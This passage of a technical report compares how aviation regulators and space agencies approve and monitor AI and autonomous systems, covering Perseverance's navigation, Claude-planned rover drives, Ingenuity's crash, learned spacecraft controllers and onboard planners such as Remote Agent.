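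EUROCAE still lists ED-324/ARP6983, the industry standard that should supply more of the detail, as a draft. In mid-2025, it planned to publish the standard by the end of that year. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting that August, gave a new target of June 2026. The target is now 31 December, but the working group still has a meeting scheduled for 7 December, so a further delay would not be surprising.

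The first edition of the standard does not cover reinforcement learning. EUROCAE plans a separate analysis, due in June 2027, of what the standard would need in order to cover it, along with use cases and supporting information. Developers of learned flight controllers, many of whom use reinforcement learning, will therefore wait longer for an applicable standard than developers of camera systems will.

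### The FAA's approach

The FAA's roadmap sets out principles but has no long list of objectives like EASA's. The FAA favours working within existing rules, starting with low-risk uses and relying on industry standards. The cruise-altitude adviser from Collins Aerospace fits this approach. The delay to ED-324/ARP6983 affects both agencies, but the FAA has less detailed guidance of its own in the meantime.

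The agencies also classify AI differently. EASA's levels depend on how the system and its user share authority, while the FAA mainly distinguishes frozen ("learned") AI from "learning" AI. Connecting a landing network to the autopilot instead of a display could make its failures more serious. EASA's levels make the network's change in authority explicit, but the network could stay in the same FAA category.

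The FAA warns against describing AI as if it were a person, while EASA calls Level 2 "human-AI teaming". The FAA's wording is clearer about responsibility, since "teaming" can suggest that a program is accountable in the way a human team member normally is. EASA's rules still hold the human user accountable for operations at Level 2.

The FAA and EASA have shared technical evidence. The FAA published a report on Daedalean's landing system in May 2022, and EASA's worked example relies heavily on it. Neither agency has settled how to approve more critical systems. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on work from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such applications with confidence.

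### Complaints about vagueness and cost

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA sets objectives but provides no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. The landing system's developer must show that the data are complete, but EASA does not say how many snowy runways the data must include.

EASA's main response is a research project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), which aimed to identify concrete ways of meeting the learning assurance objectives, according to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*. One method in Issue 2, taken from the project's interim report, is to plot the data in two or three dimensions and look for gaps and clusters. This can show a developer that images of snowy runways are scarce, but not how many more to collect.

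Some of this vagueness is reasonable. A fixed number of snow images would be too low for an aircraft based in northern Norway and pointless for one that never leaves southern Spain. EASA also tells developers to set their requirements before they choose a method for checking how well the data represent real conditions, which makes it harder to pick whichever method gives the best result. But two developers can set very different standards for similar systems, and neither can know in advance what EASA will accept.

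That uncertainty adds to the cost. EASA says that assessing completeness takes extensive expert work in most cases, and a developer who guesses wrong may have to collect and label images again. The agency responds that the effort should be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. For example, a software tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently checks its output. AIN also quotes EASA as supporting "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

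Proportionality helps most with functions like the cruise-altitude adviser, where a failure is minor, and less with a landing system, which can contribute to a hazardous failure even when it only advises. EASA says it will reconsider its ban on levels A and B once it has more experience with machine learning. Experience at levels C and D can show whether developers can meet the objectives at a reasonable cost, but showing that a network is reliable enough for level A would take far more flight hours.

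## Driving and flying on Mars

A pilot can overrule a landing system within seconds, but a radio signal takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes to reach Mars (Buntz, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*, 2026). Nobody on Earth could see a rock in front of a moving rover and stop it in time, so NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the Perseverance rover, leaves the steering to onboard software and makes most larger decisions on Earth.

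### Who decides what

The mission's scientists choose the destinations. In October 2026, Perseverance was heading for an area called Idubi, where the scientists hope to find traces of ancient hydrothermal systems, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). Engineers known as rover planners mark waypoints along the route, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and AutoNav, the onboard navigation software, chooses the path between them. A separate onboard program has adjusted the timing of the rover's activities since October 2023, as Chien, Francis and Gaines describe in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (2026). Another can pick out rocks for study.

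JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023) gives an example of this division of labour. In June 2023 the rover reached a dense field of boulders called Snowdrift Peak. Going around it would have taken weeks, so the team drove through, stopping at two boulders that interested the scientists. The straight-line route was 520 metres, but the rover drove 759. Much of the extra distance came from AutoNav steering around rocks that the planners couldn't see in orbital images.

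### How AutoNav picks a path

JPL's engineers call the current version Enhanced AutoNav, or ENav. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works.

Two cameras photograph the ground from slightly different positions, and the software measures how far each feature shifts between the two images. The distance to the feature is

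distance = f × B / d

where B is the distance between the cameras, f is their focal length in pixels and d is the shift in pixels. If B were 0.4 metres and f were 1,000, a rock 5 metres away would shift by 80 pixels and one 15 metres away by about 27. An error of one pixel would misplace the near rock by about 6 centimetres and the far one by more than half a metre.

AutoNav turns these distances into a map with one height for each small square of ground. It then fits a plane to the points in each cell of a coarser map and gives the cell a penalty based on its tilt and roughness. The penalty is infinite if the cell is too steep or lies outside the "keep-in zones" that planners can draw. Ground the cameras haven't covered gets a higher penalty than known flat ground, but the rover may still cross it.

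Perseverance can't steer while it drives, so it moves in arcs of constant curvature. In Abcouwer and colleagues' experiments, AutoNav evaluated paths made up of one of 14 initial turns followed by two three-metre arcs, with 11 options for each arc. That gives 14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694 paths, each about six metres long. The software ranks them by the time they take, a penalty for the ground they cross and an estimated penalty for getting from their far end to the goal.

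The clearance check, called Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE), comes next. For each position along a path, it finds the lowest and highest ground each wheel might touch, then calculates the worst possible tilt, suspension angles and clearance under the body. Suppose the body normally sits 60 centimetres above the ground and a 45-centimetre rock lies between the wheels. If the wheels might settle 10 centimetres lower than expected, ACE uses that lower position and calculates a clearance of 5 centimetres. If the required clearance is 10 centimetres, it rejects the path, even though the real clearance might be 15. Otsu and Ghosh (2018), in *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems*, chose these conservative bounds because calculating exactly how the rover would settle was too slow for its computer.

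Even the approximate check takes 10 to 20 milliseconds. With a check every 25 centimetres, each arc needs 12 checks. Because many paths share their first arc, the full set needs 14 × 11 × 12 + 1,694 × 12 = 22,176 checks, which would take at least 3.7 minutes. AutoNav therefore starts with the best-ranked path and normally stops after about 275 checks if it has found a safe one. It drives only the first metre of the chosen arc, or the first 30 degrees of a turn, then takes new images and plans again, much as FALCON makes only the first of its planned flap movements.

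If AutoNav hasn't found a safe path by the end of the current movement, the rover stops until it does. On difficult ground it may never find one, and planners then have to drive the rover past the obstacle themselves.

Engineers wrote all of these steps, and none is learned. According to *Neural Radiance Maps for Extraterrestrial Navigation and Path Planning* (2026), earlier Mars rovers used the same general approach but performed the steps one after another. Spirit and Opportunity had to stop every half metre to calculate, while Perseverance, which has an extra computer for images, plans as it drives. By October 2026 it had driven more than 45 kilometres, over 90 percent of them with AutoNav evaluating the terrain, compared with about 5 percent for Spirit and Opportunity.

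Mars has no satellite navigation, so the rover also has to estimate its own position, and the estimate gets worse as it drives. A 2 percent error would amount to 5 metres after 250 metres, enough to shift a keep-in zone onto ground the planners meant to exclude. Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy* reports that this uncertainty kept the rover from going beyond its record of 699.9 metres without human review. Newer software compares the rover's surroundings with orbital maps during a drive.

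### Learning which paths to check first

A poor ranking wastes checks on paths that fail. Abcouwer and colleagues trained a neural network to predict where ACE would reject the ground, and *MLNav* (Daftry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea further.

The network receives the height map and returns eight maps, one for each rover heading. Each cell contains the predicted probability that the clearance check would fail there. Training data were easy to get because the researchers could run ACE on 12,000 height maps from simulated terrain and record the results. The network matched ACE's results about 95 percent of the time on maps it had not trained on. Turbulence researchers have no such source of labels, since pilots' reports describe the air only roughly.

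MLNav adds the predictions to the cost of each path and re-sorts the list, but ACE still has to approve a path before the rover can take it. A wrong prediction can't change whether ACE approves a path, but it can waste time, lead to a longer route, or push a good path so far down the list that the rover times out. In the simulations, every failed drive ended in a timeout or without a path to the goal, and none broke a safety limit. Daftry and colleagues call this their most significant result. It is good evidence for the design but little evidence about the network, because both versions used the same ACE check.

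AutoNav normally keeps checking paths after it finds a safe one, in case another is better. Daftry and colleagues ran both versions with and without this minimum of 275 checks. On complex simulated terrain, the results were:

| | AutoNav | MLNav | AutoNav, no minimum | MLNav, no minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives that reached the goal | 69.9% | 72.5% | 69.0% | 69.3% |
| Extra distance compared with a straight line | 25.4% | 20.4% | 22.1% | 19.5% |
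| Checks per planning cycle | 377 | 283 | 216 | 90 |
| Cycles with more than 275 checks | 20% | 7.1% | 19% | 6.5% |

The learned ranking clearly saves work, but the differences in success rate are within the margin of error. When the researchers used the saved time to consider a more varied set of paths, the success rate rose to 78.8 percent. They did not report how AutoNav's conventional ranking performed with the same set, so some of that gain may come from the extra paths. Planning nine metres ahead instead of six reduced the success rate to 59.9 percent, probably because errors in the height map and in the rover's movement grow with distance.

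The paper's most striking result is a tenfold reduction in checks on real Martian terrain, reconstructed from Perseverance's images. On one drive, AutoNav made 271 checks and MLNav made 28. However, MLNav ran without the minimum, and AutoNav's figure is so close to 275 that it probably ran with it. On easy simulated terrain, removing the minimum cut AutoNav's checks from 275 to 74 without any learning, and the learned ranking then cut them to 39. Learning itself therefore probably reduced checks on Mars by closer to a factor of two.

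At 12 milliseconds per check, reducing the number of checks from 216 to 90 would save about 1.5 seconds per planning cycle. The network took 0.125 seconds to run, but that was on an Nvidia board used as a stand-in for future space computers. MLNav has not driven a rover on Mars.

ACE checks the shape of the ground, so it can also pass a smooth patch of sand in which the wheels would spin. A better ranking can't fix this. If the wheels roll one metre and the rover advances 0.7 metres, the slip is 0.3. Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive on Mars*, trained a network to predict slip from camera images, using data from about 500 Martian days of Perseverance's driving.

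Perseverance rarely slipped badly, so the data contain few examples of the ground that is most important to identify. Turbulence data have a similar gap where crews avoided rough air. Chiu and colleagues partly filled the gap in the rover data by labelling as bad ground the rocks and sand ripples that the rover had avoided, so the labels partly reflect the judgement of the planners and AutoNav.

Chiu and colleagues' network gives a low, middle and high estimate of slip for each spot. The score is the larger of the middle estimate and the gap between the high and low estimates. Sand with a middle estimate of 0.1 but a range from 0.05 to 0.6 would score 0.55, so the rover would avoid it as if it were slippery. The software averages this score with tilt and roughness in the cost map, so a wrong score could make rough ground seem easier to cross. They tested the method on a rover on Earth, with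 the network running on a separate server.

### The drives that Claude planned

In December 2025, JPL gave part of the rover planners' job to Claude, a general-purpose learned model from the AI company Anthropic that can interpret images and write code. Claude ran on Earth. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes the two drives, on 8 and 10 December. AutoNav had already been planning short paths for years, so "first" in the title refers to the use of AI to plan the waypoints.

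Claude received images from HiRISE, a camera orbiting Mars, and slope data from elevation models. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, engineers also gave it information from their years of driving rovers. Claude identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then built a continuous route from ten-metre segments. It reviewed and revised its own waypoints and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format developed for an earlier Mars mission.

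JPL then ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the quantities a rover reports about itself. These checks can reveal a command that the flight software would reject or a predicted position too close to a known hazard. But the number of variables doesn't measure how many dangers the simulation covered. Where the only images came from orbit, the simulation would omit any rock too small to appear in them.

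Engineers also reviewed the route and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. Claude had not seen the rover's ground-level images, which showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers split that part of the route into shorter segments. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows that human drivers also set the first stretch of the 10 December drive, using the rover's images. JPL's statement that the AI worked "without the input of human route planners" is therefore too strong.

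The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, with AutoNav driving between waypoints. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the paths AutoNav was evaluating from moment to moment during the second drive, and NASA's map shows where the actual route differed from the planned one within the keep-in zones. Claude had no authority over the rover, and engineers could change or discard its draft.

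These layers would have caught some mistakes more reliably than others. If Claude had put a waypoint in a boulder field, AutoNav would probably have made a detour or stopped. Sand was the more serious risk because the clearance check can miss it, so the engineers' correction mattered most there.

Two successful drives are weak evidence of reliability. Even if the routes had gone to Mars unedited, two successes would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 78 percent. The engineers estimate that using Claude this way would halve route-planning time, but neither JPL's nor Anthropic's account gives measured times or compares Claude's routes with human ones over the same ground. The drives show that a general-purpose model can produce commands that fit JPL's existing checks with little editing.

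Neither organisation appears to have announced another Claude-planned drive since. In October 2026, JPL still described the waypoints as "selected by rover planners on Earth".

### Ingenuity over smooth sand

Perseverance also carried a small helicopter, Ingenuity, to Mars. JPL designed it for up to five test flights in 30 days, but it flew 72 times in almost three years. Its rotor blades broke at the end of the last flight, on 18 January 2024. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) covers the accident.

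Ingenuity used conventional software to navigate. A camera pointing down photographed the ground, and a program tracked rocks and other features from one image to the next. In simplified form, the calculation is

speed = height × angular speed

where the angular speed is how fast a feature appears to sweep past beneath the camera. At a height of 12 metres, a pebble that moves 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) per second implies a speed of 0.6 metres per second. Over smooth sand, the program has few features to track. Slopes add another error, because if the ground is really 9 metres below and the program assumes 12, it overestimates the speed by a third.

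NASA says the system was designed for flat ground with plenty of texture, such as pebbles, and was more than sufficient for the first five flights. On Flight 70, the Ingenuity helicopter crossed its widest stretch yet of steep, nearly featureless sand ripples. Four weeks later, Flight 72 was also over this kind of terrain.

On Flight 72, Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres, hovered and took pictures. It began to descend 19 seconds into the flight and was on the ground 13 seconds later, according to IFLScience's *First Ever Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another Planet Carried Out by NASA*. The investigators think the navigation system found too few features to track, so the helicopter was moving sideways too fast when it landed. Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, cautioned that several explanations fit the data and that such an investigation has no "black boxes or eyewitnesses". At a briefing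 covered by SpaceNews, Grip said the root cause was bland terrain, "possibly in combination with high local slopes".

In this account, the software, which involved no training data, failed because it had left its operational design domain. The 71 earlier flights were good evidence that it worked over the kinds of ground they had covered, but weaker evidence that it would work over ripples. Although knowing the software's assumption didn't keep the helicopter away from the ripples, conventional design did make the failure easier to explain. Engineers could state the assumption in a sentence and trace the crash to it from Earth. With a neural network, they might have had to guess which property of the sand had caused the trouble.

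### Why a rover can stop

Perseverance covered 246 metres in two and a half hours on 10 December, or about 1.6 metres a minute. At that speed it can stop almost at once, and on firm ground it can then stand still until people on Earth have studied the images. It doesn't need to know its position to do this. An unnecessary stop mainly wastes time, so engineers can accept a clearance check that rejects many safe paths.

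Ingenuity had no equivalent once it was in the air. A helicopter needs to know its speed to hover in place, and it must stop moving sideways before it can land safely. If Ingenuity lost its camera data and its estimate of vertical was off by one degree, Martian gravity, about 3.7 metres per second squared, would accelerate it sideways at 3.7 × sin 1°, or 0.065 metres per second squared. After 13 seconds, the length of its last descent, it would be moving at 0.84 metres per second and would have drifted 5.5 metres. A monitor could have detected that the camera was tracking too few features, but the helicopter would still have needed another way to measure its speed.

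An airliner or fighter must keep moving forward to stay in the air, so its fallback must be a manoeuvre, such as the F-16's pull-up or the X-62A's level turn. The aircraft is still flying when the manoeuvre ends. If a learned controller fails halfway across an ocean, the backup may have to fly for hours and then land.

MLNav's division of labour is harder to copy on an aircraft. A rover waits if every path on its list fails the check, but an aircraft can't. If a conventional check rejected the aircraft's commands, it would need a proven backup manoeuvre to fly instead, as in the Simplex architecture.

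Stopping has limits on Mars too. Abcouwer and colleagues point out that frequent stops wear the wheels and brakes. A stop also comes too late if the wheels have already sunk. Spirit drove into soft sand in 2009 and never got out, and JPL says the Martian winter disabled it the next year. How soon Perseverance stops also depends on limits people set. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) report that the rover operated with higher tolerances for tilt and slip while it climbed and explored the rim of Jezero Crater. The higher tolerances let it drive on steeper ground but left less safety margin.

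People can also stop the rover to keep it within the conditions its software was built for. When Perseverance is driving towards the Sun, its team parks it by mid-afternoon because glare spoils the navigation images. A helicopter's team has to make the comparable decision before takeoff, by keeping it on the ground.

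## Spacecraft that control their attitude and spacecraft that choose their tasks

A satellite stays in orbit whichever way it points, so a small one can often tumble for a while without harm. This makes attitude, the direction a spacecraft faces, relatively safe to give to a learned controller. Two teams did so in 2025, for minutes at a time. Software has been choosing some of the tasks that spacecraft do next since 1999.

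### LeLaR on the InnoCube satellite

Many satellites turn themselves with reaction wheels, which are motor-driven flywheels. When a motor spins a wheel one way, the satellite turns the other way, because their total angular momentum stays the same. InnoCube is a 4.2-kilogram satellite from the University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin. Its rotational inertia around each of its two wider axes is about 750 times that of one of its wheels, so spinning a wheel up from rest to 1,500 revolutions per minute turns the satellite at about 12 degrees per second.

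*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that commands these wheels. Once a second, the network receives 39 numbers, including the attitude error, turning rates, wheel speeds and magnetic field. Most are given for both the current second and the one before, which, together with the last command, shows how the satellite is responding. The network then returns a torque command for each of the three wheels.

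The team trained the network entirely in simulation using reinforcement learning. The reward rose sharply when the attitude error fell below about 1 degree, and dropped if the satellite turned faster than 10 degrees per second or the commands changed abruptly. The last phase of training took a billion one-second steps, about 32 years of simulated flight. The team varied the satellite's inertia by up to 15 percent, along with its orbit, sensor noise and stray magnetism, so that the network would not depend on one exact model.

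An early version of the learned controller first took control on 30 October 2025. It reached its target in 114 seconds and stayed within 1 degree on every axis for the remaining four and a half minutes of data. On 17 December, a retrained version made seven turns and got within 1 degree of the target each time, within the 15-minute limit for each test. InnoCube's standard controller, a conventional program that responds to the attitude error and the turning rate, had achieved this accuracy within the limit on three of seven turns two days earlier. Djebko and colleagues don't use these results to rank the two controllers, because engineers had tuned the standard one for a mission that needed accuracy no finer than 17 degrees.

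The 1-degree figure also depends on the gyroscope. InnoCube has no star tracker, so in these tests the software estimated attitude by adding up the measured turning rates. With a constant gyroscope error of 0.02 degrees per second, typical of what the team assumed for one axis in training, the satellite would drift 2 degrees in 100 seconds while the controller registered no error. The tests are good evidence about the controller, but they don't show that InnoCube could keep a telescope pointed at a star.

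A separate conventional program, the Safety Cage, compares wheel speeds and turning rates with preset limits. If the satellite exceeds one, the program switches the network off and sends no more commands. The standard controller does not take over, and operators have to reset the system. InnoCube can tolerate this because the solar panels on all its long sides generate enough power even while it tumbles.

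The check on turning rate matters because the wheels' speed limits alone would not keep the satellite within the permitted 20 degrees per second. The satellite is much easier to spin about its long axis, and a wheel at its limit of 700 revolutions per minute would turn it around that axis at roughly 24 degrees per second. The Safety Cage never had to intervene, so the flights did not test it.

### A flying robot inside the space station

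On 27 May 2025, five months before InnoCube's first test, the US Naval Research Laboratory used a learned controller to fly Astrobee, a 30-centimetre, fan-propelled cube inside the International Space Station. Djebko and colleagues call InnoCube's controller the first AI attitude controller to succeed in orbit. But Astrobee's network had already controlled its orientation, so the claim holds only if a robot inside a station doesn't count as a spacecraft.

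Astrobee's network receives the robot's velocity and turning rate and its errors in position and orientation. It returns three forces and three torques, which existing software converts into fan thrust. Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, trained it on 10,000 simulated robots at once. Training began with a single half-metre move and passed through 22 levels, in which the target and the robot's mass varied increasingly. In simulation, the network ended within 10 centimetres and 20 degrees of the target in 92 percent of cases, compared with less than 10 percent for one trained without the levels.

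Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) report that the flight test, which the laboratory called APIARY, included eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes. The half-metre undocking move fell slightly short but was within tolerance. The standard controller was more accurate than the network, but its results came from an ideal simulation, while the network's came from the real flight. Coping with a changed mass was one of the team's main aims, but learning showed no clear advantage there, since the standard controller coped about as well in simulation.

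The first attempt to dock failed, possibly because Astrobee misjudged its own position. When the position error passed a preset limit, the onboard software switched to the standard controller, which held the robot still. An operator then ordered a second attempt, and this time the network docked the robot. The switch followed the same principle as the Simplex architecture, and it worked on a real failure. But the standard controller uses the same position estimates as the network, so it would offer little protection if they were badly wrong.

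| | InnoCube | Astrobee |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 39 numbers, including attitude error, turning rates, wheel speeds and magnetic field | Position and orientation errors, velocity, turning rate |
| Outputs | Three wheel torques | Three forces and three torques |
| Training | Simulation only | Simulation only, with checks on a ground robot before flight |
| Time in control | Up to 15 minutes per test | About 7 minutes |
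| Error | Under 1 degree per axis, by gyroscope | Within 10 centimetres and 20 degrees on successful moves |
| Response to a breached limit | Satellite drifts without commands | Standard controller holds position |

### The gap between simulation and orbit

Simulators always leave something out, so a controller trained in one faces a distribution shift as soon as it flies. InnoCube's wheels sometimes failed to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after they were turned on, and their measured speeds could jump by more than 150 revolutions per minute. The simulation included neither fault. On 17 December the network still reached its targets, but it took 44 to 96 seconds per turn, compared with 14 to 38 in simulation, a delay the satellite could tolerate.

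Radiation adds a fault that is rare on the ground, in which a charged particle flips a single bit in a computer's memory. If a network weight of 0.5 is stored in the usual 32-bit format, flipping the last bit changes it by about 0.00000006, but flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The gain in a conventional controller can be corrupted in the same way, but InnoCube's network has about 11,000 numbers to protect. Software can detect altered weights by regularly comparing their checksum with a stored one, and a cap on the wheel commands limits what a corrupted network can do. Tests of 15 minutes are too short to show how well these defences work.

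Spacecraft processors are also slow, partly because they have little electrical power and partly because chips that resist radiation lag behind ordinary ones. A trained controller can still run fast enough on them. InnoCube's processor runs at 40 megahertz with 256 kilobytes of memory, and one pass through the network takes 38 milliseconds, about 4 percent of the time available. Training needs far more computing power, so engineers do it on the ground and send up the trained network.

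When something serious goes wrong, many spacecraft enter safe mode, in which they stop normal work, turn their solar panels towards the Sun and contact the ground. Pointing at the Sun takes attitude control, so a learned controller should not be the only program on board that can do it. Recovering from safe mode also takes time. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that NASA's Deep Space 1 probe shut down its normal operations after a fault on 6 May 1999, and that its team needed about a week to recover. The team could not postpone the probe's asteroid encounter, which was due in July.

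### Evidence in stages

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a "trust gap" in which operators won't trust autonomous systems without more testing, but give systems they don't trust few chances to be tested. The paper proposes replacing the simulation with real parts one stage at a time.

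Testing starts with thousands of quick runs in a simple simulator, then moves to a more detailed one. Next, the software runs on the flight processor while a simulator supplies the sensor readings and responds to each command. Engineers use a simulator here, although playing back recorded data would be easier, because a recording can't show how one decision changes the situation for the next. They then add the real attitude-control electronics and reaction wheels. Robot arms or air bearings can imitate the spacecraft's motion before the final test in orbit.

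Hobbs and colleagues applied this to a neural network on a small satellite. The network chose directions for the satellite to face, and conventional software did the turning. The satellite had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of an assigned direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. The team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight processor and eight with the attitude-control hardware. They skipped the robot arms because the network used no camera. The processor tests showed that the network was sending new directions before the satellite had settled from the last turn, and exposed an error in how the software calculated those directions. Eight or ten runs are far too few to measure a failure rate, but they can reveal such mistakes.

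In orbit, the network turned the sensor away when the Sun moved close to the assigned direction. It kept the 45-degree limit but broke the 30-degree one after about 1,250 seconds. A separate statistical program that monitors the network's internal signals had begun to predict worse performance at about 900 seconds. The network broke one requirement to meet another, but people had set both limits and trained it to keep the sensor away from the Sun.

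Simulated and measured attitudes usually differed by less than 5 degrees. The team made this comparison after the flight and started the simulations from the satellite's actual initial state, so the result is better evidence that the simulator models the satellite accurately than that it can forecast a flight. Hobbs and colleagues expect ground tests to give trends and bounds rather than exact predictions.

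*Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Vidal Franco and Neophytides, 2026) also recommends gradual deployment, in-flight monitoring and a deterministic fallback. Astrobee's fallback was its standard controller, and InnoCube's was to stop.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

On 17 May 1999, after Deep Space 1 had recovered, NASA let a program called Remote Agent command it. The program had no trained model. NASA's *Remote Agent Experiment Validation* calls it model-based, which here means that engineers described how the spacecraft's parts behave and the software reasoned from those descriptions.

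People on the ground supplied the goals, such as photographing certain asteroids for navigation and running the ion engine for certain periods. An onboard planner scheduled the turns, photographs and engine burns. If there wasn't time to photograph every asteroid, it could drop the low-priority ones. Other parts of the program carried out the plan, diagnosed faults and triggered replanning if the plan failed. Controllers could change the goals during the flight or shut the program down with one command.

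The team tested Remote Agent in stages similar to those Hobbs and colleagues used 27 years later. They ran hundreds of variations on simple testbeds, where they found and fixed more than 800 bugs in six months. On one of the most realistic testbeds, they could run only ten tests in four weeks. Some tests also covered the wrong conditions. They were based on turns taking at most 20 minutes, when real ones could take over an hour, and the planner sometimes ran out of time on the resulting planning problems.

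In flight, the planner coped with a simulated camera fault by making a new plan that left the camera on. But by about 7 a.m. the next day, Remote Agent had failed to turn off the ion engine. Two threads, parts of the program that run side by side, were each waiting for the other. In a typical fault of this kind, a thread checks for a message, finds none and pauses until one arrives. If the message arrives between the check and the pause, the thread misses it and never resumes. To prevent this, the code needed a critical section, a stretch that other threads can't interrupt, but the programmers had left it out.

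According to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the fault. If every run had the same chance of stalling, we could be 95 percent confident that the chance was below about one in a thousand. The stall on the first flight suggests that timing was different on the spacecraft than on the ground, or that a long run gave the fault more opportunities to occur. Formal verification might have caught the fault. Researchers had already found five timing errors in an early version by using a model checker, which works through the possible orders of events.

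The team quickly wrote a fix, but the Deep Space 1 project refused to upload it because there had been too little time to test it. Managers preferred the existing version, whose known fault was unlikely to recur in a short run, to a new one with no track record. Remote Agent ran again for six hours on 21 May and handled three more simulated failures, which completed its objectives.

Nayak and colleagues believed that the experiment had made NASA missions more willing to use such software. Garret (2012), in *The Remote Agent Experiment*, called the experiment "a resounding technological success, but a political disaster". The next major example lasted much longer, but close to Earth and on a satellite that had already finished its main mission.

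### The Autonomous Sciencecraft

Earth Observing-1, a NASA satellite, began running the Autonomous Sciencecraft software in 2003. Scientists sent up a list of places to watch, such as Mount Etna. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) describes how the satellite photographed a site and analysed the image on board. If the software found fresh lava, it added a goal to photograph the volcano again. If nothing had changed, it could discard the image and leave the radio link free for other uses. It could also replace a cloudy target with the next one on the list.

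Most of the detectors were simple. One counted unusually hot pixels and compared the total with an earlier image, and another measured the share of a lake's pixels that showed ice instead of water. Experts chose most of the thresholds by hand. The team later tried learned classifiers, which did as well or better.

A conventional planner, CASPER, fitted each new goal into the timetable by repairing conflicts one at a time. Suppose two observations scheduled for the same time each need 60 watts, and the satellite can supply only 100. CASPER might move one to a later orbit, check whether that caused a new conflict, and continue until none remained. Replanning took tens of minutes with the roughly 4 million instructions per second of processing available to it. The delay was acceptable because separate flight software handled anything urgent.

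That flight software also had its own fault protection. The planner and the program that carried out its plans also checked safety limits, and all the new software ran on the data recorder's processor instead of the main one. According to JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*, the Sciencecraft became the satellite's primary operations system in November 2004 and saved about $1 million a year. JPL lists 1,470 science scenarios and 257 positive triggers by the time the satellite retired in 2017. The satellite took more than 67,000 images, so the great majority probably came from ordinary requests.

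### Looking ahead for clouds

Clouds can block an Earth-observing satellite's view up to two-thirds of the time. In July 2025, JPL tested a system called dynamic targeting on CogniSAT-6, a briefcase-sized commercial satellite. According to JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025), the satellite tilts forward to photograph the ground about 500 kilometres ahead, and the system has 60 to 90 seconds to select where to aim before the satellite passes over that area.

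A neural network marks the clouds in the first image. Conventional software then averages the cloud cover along the satellite's path to find the clearest strip and aims at it. Engineers calculate the angle for each strip beforehand, allowing for the Earth's rotation, which can move the ground by 42 kilometres in 90 seconds at the equator. If the whole scene is cloudy, the software can cancel the photograph.

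Machine learning has changed how spacecraft recognize what they observe more than how they choose what to do next. JPL had already run learned classifiers for cloud, water and heat on CogniSAT-6 more than 30 times (JPL, 2025), and one of them estimated that 21 percent of an area near Valencia was flooded in November 2024. Earth Observing-1 mostly used hand-set thresholds for this recognition. On both spacecraft, ordinary software followed human-written rules to decide how to respond to the result.

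| | Remote Agent | Autonomous Sciencecraft | Dynamic targeting, first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals people fixed | Asteroids to photograph, periods of engine thrust | Sites to watch and events to look for | Clear images of the ground on a chosen pass |
| What it could refuse | Low-priority photographs that didn't fit | Cloudy or unchanged images | A cloudy photograph |
| What it could reorder | Activities in its plan | Observations and downlinks | Nothing, though it could re-aim the camera |
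| What it could add | Recovery actions and a new plan after a fault | Follow-up observations | Nothing |
| What made the choice | Conventional planner | Conventional planner | Conventional rule applied to a learned cloud map |
| Status | Trial, about 35 hours | In service from November 2004 | Trial |

JPL planned to look for storms and fires next, and to run a year-long demonstration in 2026–2027 in which satellites would assign tasks to themselves and to one another.

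Spacecraft have therefore made small mission decisions for more than 25 years, mostly with conventional planning software and always from a narrow set of options. The Autonomous Sciencecraft could give up a cloudy view of one volcano for a clear view of another because scientists had put both on its list, but it could not decide whether the satellite should stop watching volcanoes and do something else.

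## Why authority over a mission differs from authority over control

People set the goals for the Autonomous Sciencecraft, and they do the same for the other systems in this comparison:

| System and status | Output | Who sets the goal | Time to act | Independent check | Fallback | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTGN turbulence map: in service, ground, conventional | Turbulence intensity | Crew and dispatcher | Minutes to hours | Measurements from aircraft | Seat belts, the crew's judgement | FAA safety panel, comparison with measurements |
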